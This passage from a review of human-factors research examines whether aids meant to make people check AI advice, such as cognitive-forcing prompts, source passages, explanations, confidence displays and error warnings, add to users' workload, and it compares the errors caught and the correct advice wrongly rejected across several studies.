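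The level of automation has a more consistent effect. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation generally lowers workload and improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over when the automation fails. Poor recovery therefore accompanied low workload in the meta-analysis, but in the 2025 experiment it accompanied workload that was high relative to a person's own average. These findings are compatible, because more automation can both lighten the job and make the operator less aware of the situation, while an unusually busy moment can overwhelm her at any level of automation.

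### The timing of the measurement

The direction of the relationship seems to depend on whether the workload measurement includes the work of checking:

| Study | Did the researchers vary the demands? | When the load was measured | Load that went with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, through the difficulty of the images | Before the advice appeared | High |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Only through the type of automation | Before each failure | High, relative to the person's own average |
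| Lyell and colleagues | Yes, through the length of the scenarios | For the scenario, including any checking | Low, for omission errors |

Ma and colleagues did not vary how demanding the work was, and neither did Lyell and Coiera, who compared tasks from different studies. Zhang and colleagues did vary it, by choosing images of different difficulty, but they compared decisions according to the brain activity they recorded. Their main result is therefore partly a correlation.

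Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, and these three differ in much more than timing. But their results fit the pattern we would expect from the distinction between demand and effort.

A better experiment would vary the demands on people without changing how hard the advice is to judge. Doctors could review the same prescriptions with the same alerts, some while answering messages from a ward and others uninterrupted. They would rate the pressure they felt just before each alert appeared and, once they had dealt with it, rate the effort it had taken. The computer would log what they opened. If the messages reduced checking, overload would have caused at least some of the deference. If checking stayed the same but doctors who skipped it still reported less effort, it would be more likely that deferring had saved them effort or that something else had caused both.

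To separate the two explanations, the researchers would also have to vary the checking, for example by requiring half of the doctors to open the drug reference. If the requirement raised the workload ratings of doctors who would otherwise have skipped the reference, their low ratings would have come at least partly from the effort saved by skipping it.

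## Do aids that make people check AI advice add to workload?

A hospital could require its doctors to open the drug reference before they respond to an alert, which would add a step. Or it could display the relevant lines of the reference next to the alert, so that a check takes ten seconds instead of a minute. Both measures encourage checking, but we would expect the first to increase workload and the second to reduce it.

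### When is a check worth the effort?

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will check the advice if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × benefit of avoiding the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose the prescribing doctor believes that 5% of the program's advice is wrong and that the drug reference would reveal 80% of those mistakes. Suppose also that she would do 30 minutes of extra work to avoid one mistake. She would then spend up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes on a check, so she would open the reference if it took one minute but not two. If she believed that only 1% of the advice was wrong, she would spend up to about 14 seconds.

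A warning about errors raises a professional's estimate of how often the AI's advice is wrong. Making her responsible for the decision raises the benefit of avoiding a mistake, and presenting the evidence clearly reduces the effort of checking. An interface that makes her think before she can continue takes away her choice about whether to check.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a cost-benefit account of this kind. People accepted wrong advice less often when good performance earned them a bonus, and more often when the AI's explanations were hard to understand. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the researchers made the task harder, probably because on an easy task people can check the answer themselves and an explanation saves them little effort. People also gave up money to have an AI's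 help on harder tasks, or an AI with clearer explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

A choice that makes sense for the doctor may still be bad for the patient, because the doctor does the checking but the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong prescription.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think analytically before they can proceed. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. Interfaces that give AI advice usually do this by making people decide before they see the advice, making them wait for it, or showing it only when they ask.

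These forms probably add different kinds of workload. A doctor who must decide first has to do the whole task unaided, so the program saves her very little thinking. Waiting for the advice adds time pressure and perhaps irritation, but she can think about something else during the wait. Asking for the advice takes only one click.

Research on cognitive forcing for AI advice largely starts with *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the simpler approach of showing people an explanation for each recommendation. This result doesn't show whether people also rejected more correct advice.

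People did not tend to trust and prefer the designs with which they performed best. According to one later paper, people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. According to another, forcing took more of their mental capacity. People who enjoy demanding thought (a high *need for cognition*) also benefited more than others, so forcing may be least helpful to the people most inclined to defer.

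Deciding first doesn't always improve decisions, and it did not clearly make Wang and colleagues' trainee teachers more accurate.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many newer AI tools write a plan before they produce a document, and the user is supposed to check both. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether requiring users to answer questions about the plan helps. In sessions of about an hour, 214 people recruited online each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained an error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

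The researchers assigned people to one of four conditions. In the *assumptions* condition, people picked a step of the plan and identified the AI's assumptions with the help of multiple-choice answers. In the *what-if* condition, they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Afterwards, everyone wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers used this feedback to judge whether each person had noticed the error.

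| Condition | People | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Mental demand of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Between the extremes | Most | No prompt to rate |
| Assumptions | 45 | Least | Least | Lowest |
| What-if | 50 | Most | Second most | Similar to both prompts |
| Both prompts | 59 | Between the extremes | Second least | Similar to what-if |

The only statistically significant difference in the two columns on advice was that people accepted wrong advice less often with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt. None of the prompts was clearly better than having no prompt. The reported effect size implies that the test treated 285 judgements by 95 people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

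Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a mixed model that allowed for the repeated judgements, and it seems to contradict their main result. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with none and 58% with the what-if prompt, so the assumptions prompt, which did best in the raw results, now does worst. Most likely, someone coded accuracy backwards. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, which puts the conditions in the same order as the raw results. The model also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, as backward coding would.

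Even with this correction, it remains unclear whether the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt. The paper gives a p-value of 0.002 for that comparison in one place and, after adjusting for multiple comparisons, 0.33 in another. Adjusting for six comparisons should raise 0.002 to only about 0.012.

Average workload across five of the NASA-TLX scales did not differ significantly between the four groups. However, people rated the assumptions prompt itself as significantly less demanding than the two prompts together. It may have seemed easy because it gave them a place to start on a review they had to do anyway. One of the 12 people interviewed separately said the assumptions prompt guided them on what path to take, while another called the what-if prompt "more mental work than I expected".

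Participants in the control group were also less passive than most users at work. They had to rate whether each draft was ready and write feedback on it, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. These tasks required some checking and added some workload, so the experiment may understate both how much adding prompts to an ordinary tool would help and how much workload it would add.

People who answered both prompts found them significantly more helpful than people who answered either one alone, but they didn't catch significantly more errors. A company that chose prompts by asking users what helped might therefore choose the more demanding version for no clear gain.

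### Passages and explanations

An aid can also make the evidence easier to find. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 crowd workers judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

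| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

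The last two rows are calculations from the two rows above them. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the full article, this gives (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 74%. Irons and colleagues confirm that people given explanations were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either other group.

Passages and explanations reduced workload by almost the same amount, about ten points on a 100-point scale, but people with passages caught twice as many wrong answers. Overall accuracy differed little, because people with explanations rejected very few right answers, which made up for most of the errors they missed. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had rarely opened the supporting information, so the similar workload ratings are not due to people ignoring the passages.

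Passages may not be the better choice when errors are rare, as with the two readers of scans. If ten of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those with passages would catch about eight errors and reject about 157 right answers, while those with explanations would catch four errors and reject about 19 right answers. Passages would therefore catch four more errors but lead to 138 more needless rejections, each of which someone may have to investigate. This could be worthwhile in a drug trial but probably not in a newsletter.

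The aids' effect on accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, accuracy was similar with all three aids. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people with passages may have rejected right answers because three paragraphs can't confirm a summary that draws on, say, ten.

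Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on hard tasks, but Irons and colleagues found that they increased it, especially for the harder answers. The explanations' different purposes may account for this. An explanation makes checking easier if people can verify it with less effort than the task itself takes. Irons and colleagues asked the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants could not compare this apparent second opinion with the article, so it mostly gave them a reason to accept the answer. An AI instructed to look for mistakes, or to quote the relevant sentence, might have had a very different effect.

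Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested explanations on 23 health professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. The professionals decided whether to admit ten fictional patients. For the first five, they saw a computer model's recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw a chart of the factors behind the score and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. In each set, the model wrongly recommended sending one patient home. That patient needed to stay in hospital because of complications or risks from cancer treatment, which the model did not consider.

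Fifteen of the 23 followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The explanation may not account for this difference, because the two recommendations concerned different patients, whom everyone saw in the same order, and the second patient may have been easier to recognise as an emergency. The charts may also not have helped much, because the model did not take the cancer complications into account, and a chart of the factors a model used doesn't necessarily remind a doctor of the ones it left out.

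The study has decision times but no workload ratings. When the professionals agreed with the model, they took a median of 38 seconds with explanations and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with explanations and 61 without, though this difference could be due to chance. Explanations may speed up decisions when they support what the professional already thinks and slow them down when they don't. But everyone worked without explanations first, so practice could explain why they agreed faster with them.

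### Showing how sure the AI is

An uncertainty display should show people which advice to check, so they can save their effort on the rest. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared two such displays in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. The 104 participants, about half of them students, answered customers' emails with the help of an AI that ranked eight standard replies to each email. One group saw a coloured traffic light beside each reply, and the other saw a decimal number such as 0.57. The AI's first choice was wrong for two of ten emails, and both times it ranked the correct reply second.

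The average NASA-TLX score was 32 with traffic lights and 27 with decimals. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with anything from no difference to about ten points. It is a little surprising that traffic lights did not feel easier, since they look simpler. Markus and colleagues suggest this is because decimals always indicate a first choice, while two lights of the same colour leave the decision to the user.

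The results for the two wrong recommendations point in opposite directions:

| Display of the first and second replies | Correct with traffic lights | Correct with decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and red, or 0.50 and 0.24 | 84% | 96% |
| Yellow and yellow, or 0.57 and 0.43 | 88% | 66% |

In the first case, the red light marked the correct reply as poor. In the second, the equal lights encouraged people to compare both replies, whereas the decimals favoured the wrong one. Averaged over the two emails, people caught 86% of the wrong recommendations with traffic lights and 81% with decimals. On the other eight emails, where the recommendation was right, they rejected it 8% of the time with traffic lights and 5% with decimals.

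Two emails are too few to choose between the displays, and the experiment had no group without a display, so it can't show whether either one is better than no display. The researchers also designed the display to show uncertainty when the AI was wrong, which gave participants an unusually useful signal. A real program can show high confidence in wrong advice, and a doctor who checks only the uncertain advice will miss those errors.

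### Warning people or making them responsible

Instructions are the easiest aid to add because they require no change to the program. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

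A control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to justify it.

The warning increased checking on some measures. For the first job, warned participants visited an average of 15.2 pages with details of applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. Differences in time and clicks were not significant. For the second job, the increase was in transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot:

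| Use of the transcripts, second job | Control group | Warned group | Responsible group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 seconds | 32 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Clicks | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Pages visited | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

All three differences between the warned and control groups were significant. Making people responsible had no significant effect on any measure. Perhaps all the participants already felt responsible because they knew researchers would evaluate their choices.

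Neither instruction improved the choice of applicants. People in every group chose an average of between 4.1 and 4.5 suitable applicants out of five, so there was little room for improvement. For the second job, the warning also seems to have led people to check the wrong material, since the dashboard's errors concerned qualifications and other requirements, not the personality questions in the transcripts. People who looked at more of the applicants' main pages chose better, but they may have been more careful in general.

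Kupfer and colleagues did not collect workload ratings, and time is only a rough substitute for them. The average times on all the pages below the overview add up to 231 seconds in the warned group and 310 in the control group for the first job, and to 337 and 344 seconds for the second. So the warning doesn't seem to have made the task longer. Participants may have spread their attention over more pages instead.

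The warned group also gave its own decisions higher ratings than the control group gave theirs, at 4.3 against 3.7 out of 5, although its choices were no better. Two of the four questions were about whether people had considered all the information or accepted the assessments unchecked, so part of the difference reflects the checking itself. A warning could make people work harder without raising their total NASA-TLX score, because greater confidence on the performance scale could offset higher effort ratings.

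### The costs and benefits together

Few studies measure everything needed to judge an aid:

| Aid and comparison | Workload | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt, compared with none | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| What-if prompt, compared with none | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
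| Passages, compared with full article | 9.7 against 11.6 out of 20 | 81% against 74% | 16% against 9% |
| AI explanation, compared with full article | 9.5 against 11.6 out of 20 | 41% against 74% | 2% against 9% |
| Traffic lights, compared with decimals | 32 against 27 out of 100 | 86% against 81% | 8% against 5% |
| Charts, compared with score alone | Not rated | 52% against 35%, for different patients | Not reported separately |
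| Error warning, compared with basic instructions | Not rated | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |

On this evidence, checking aids don't have to add to workload. Passages reduced workload without making people miss more errors, though people also rejected more right answers. The evidence that cognitive forcing adds to workload comes mainly from earlier work, and the newer prompts about plans made no measurable difference compared with no prompt.

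### Would the gains last a working day?

None of these experiments lasted much more than an hour, and Irons and colleagues' took about 17 minutes. A small burden can add up over a full day. A 20-second prompt on each prescription would add 50 minutes to the day of a doctor who writes 150. She may come to resent the prompt, or start clicking the first answer without reading the question. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people explored more assumptions than they had to, but they saw the prompt only five times.

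On the effort-benefit account, warnings should also lose their effect over time. After a week of correct advice, the doctor will lower her estimate of how often the program is wrong, and by the end of a tiring shift each check will take her more effort. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating the warning regularly, or planting errors and pointing out the ones that people miss. Planted errors would keep her estimate high, but they would also add work, and a hospital would need a reliable way to remove them before they reached a patient. Aids that make checking easier should stay effective for longer, because a tired person needs less effort to use them. Nobody seems to have tested this over a working day.

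A hospital could limit the burden by requiring a check only when the program is uncertain or a mistake would be especially harmful. If one prescription in ten needed a check, the 50 minutes would fall to five. But the doctor might then assume the advice is safe whenever she isn't prompted to check it, much as she might when no alert appears.

### From crowd workers to professionals

Professionals should check more than crowd workers do, because they have more at stake and their knowledge makes many checks easier. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an AI's explanations than members of the public were. But professionals have other patients or clients waiting, so they have less time to spare for checking. A prompt that helps a beginner decide where to start may only slow down an expert who would have looked there anyway.

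In the study of cancer patients, 11 of the 23 health professionals followed the wrong advice even with an explanation, so professional knowledge isn't enough to prevent this. Those who rated their own expertise lower tended to find the tool more helpful, so an aid might affect junior and senior staff differently. That study did not measure workload, and the studies that did tested students, crowd workers or other volunteers on tasks outside their jobs. We therefore don't know how much any of these aids would raise or lower workload for professionals at work.
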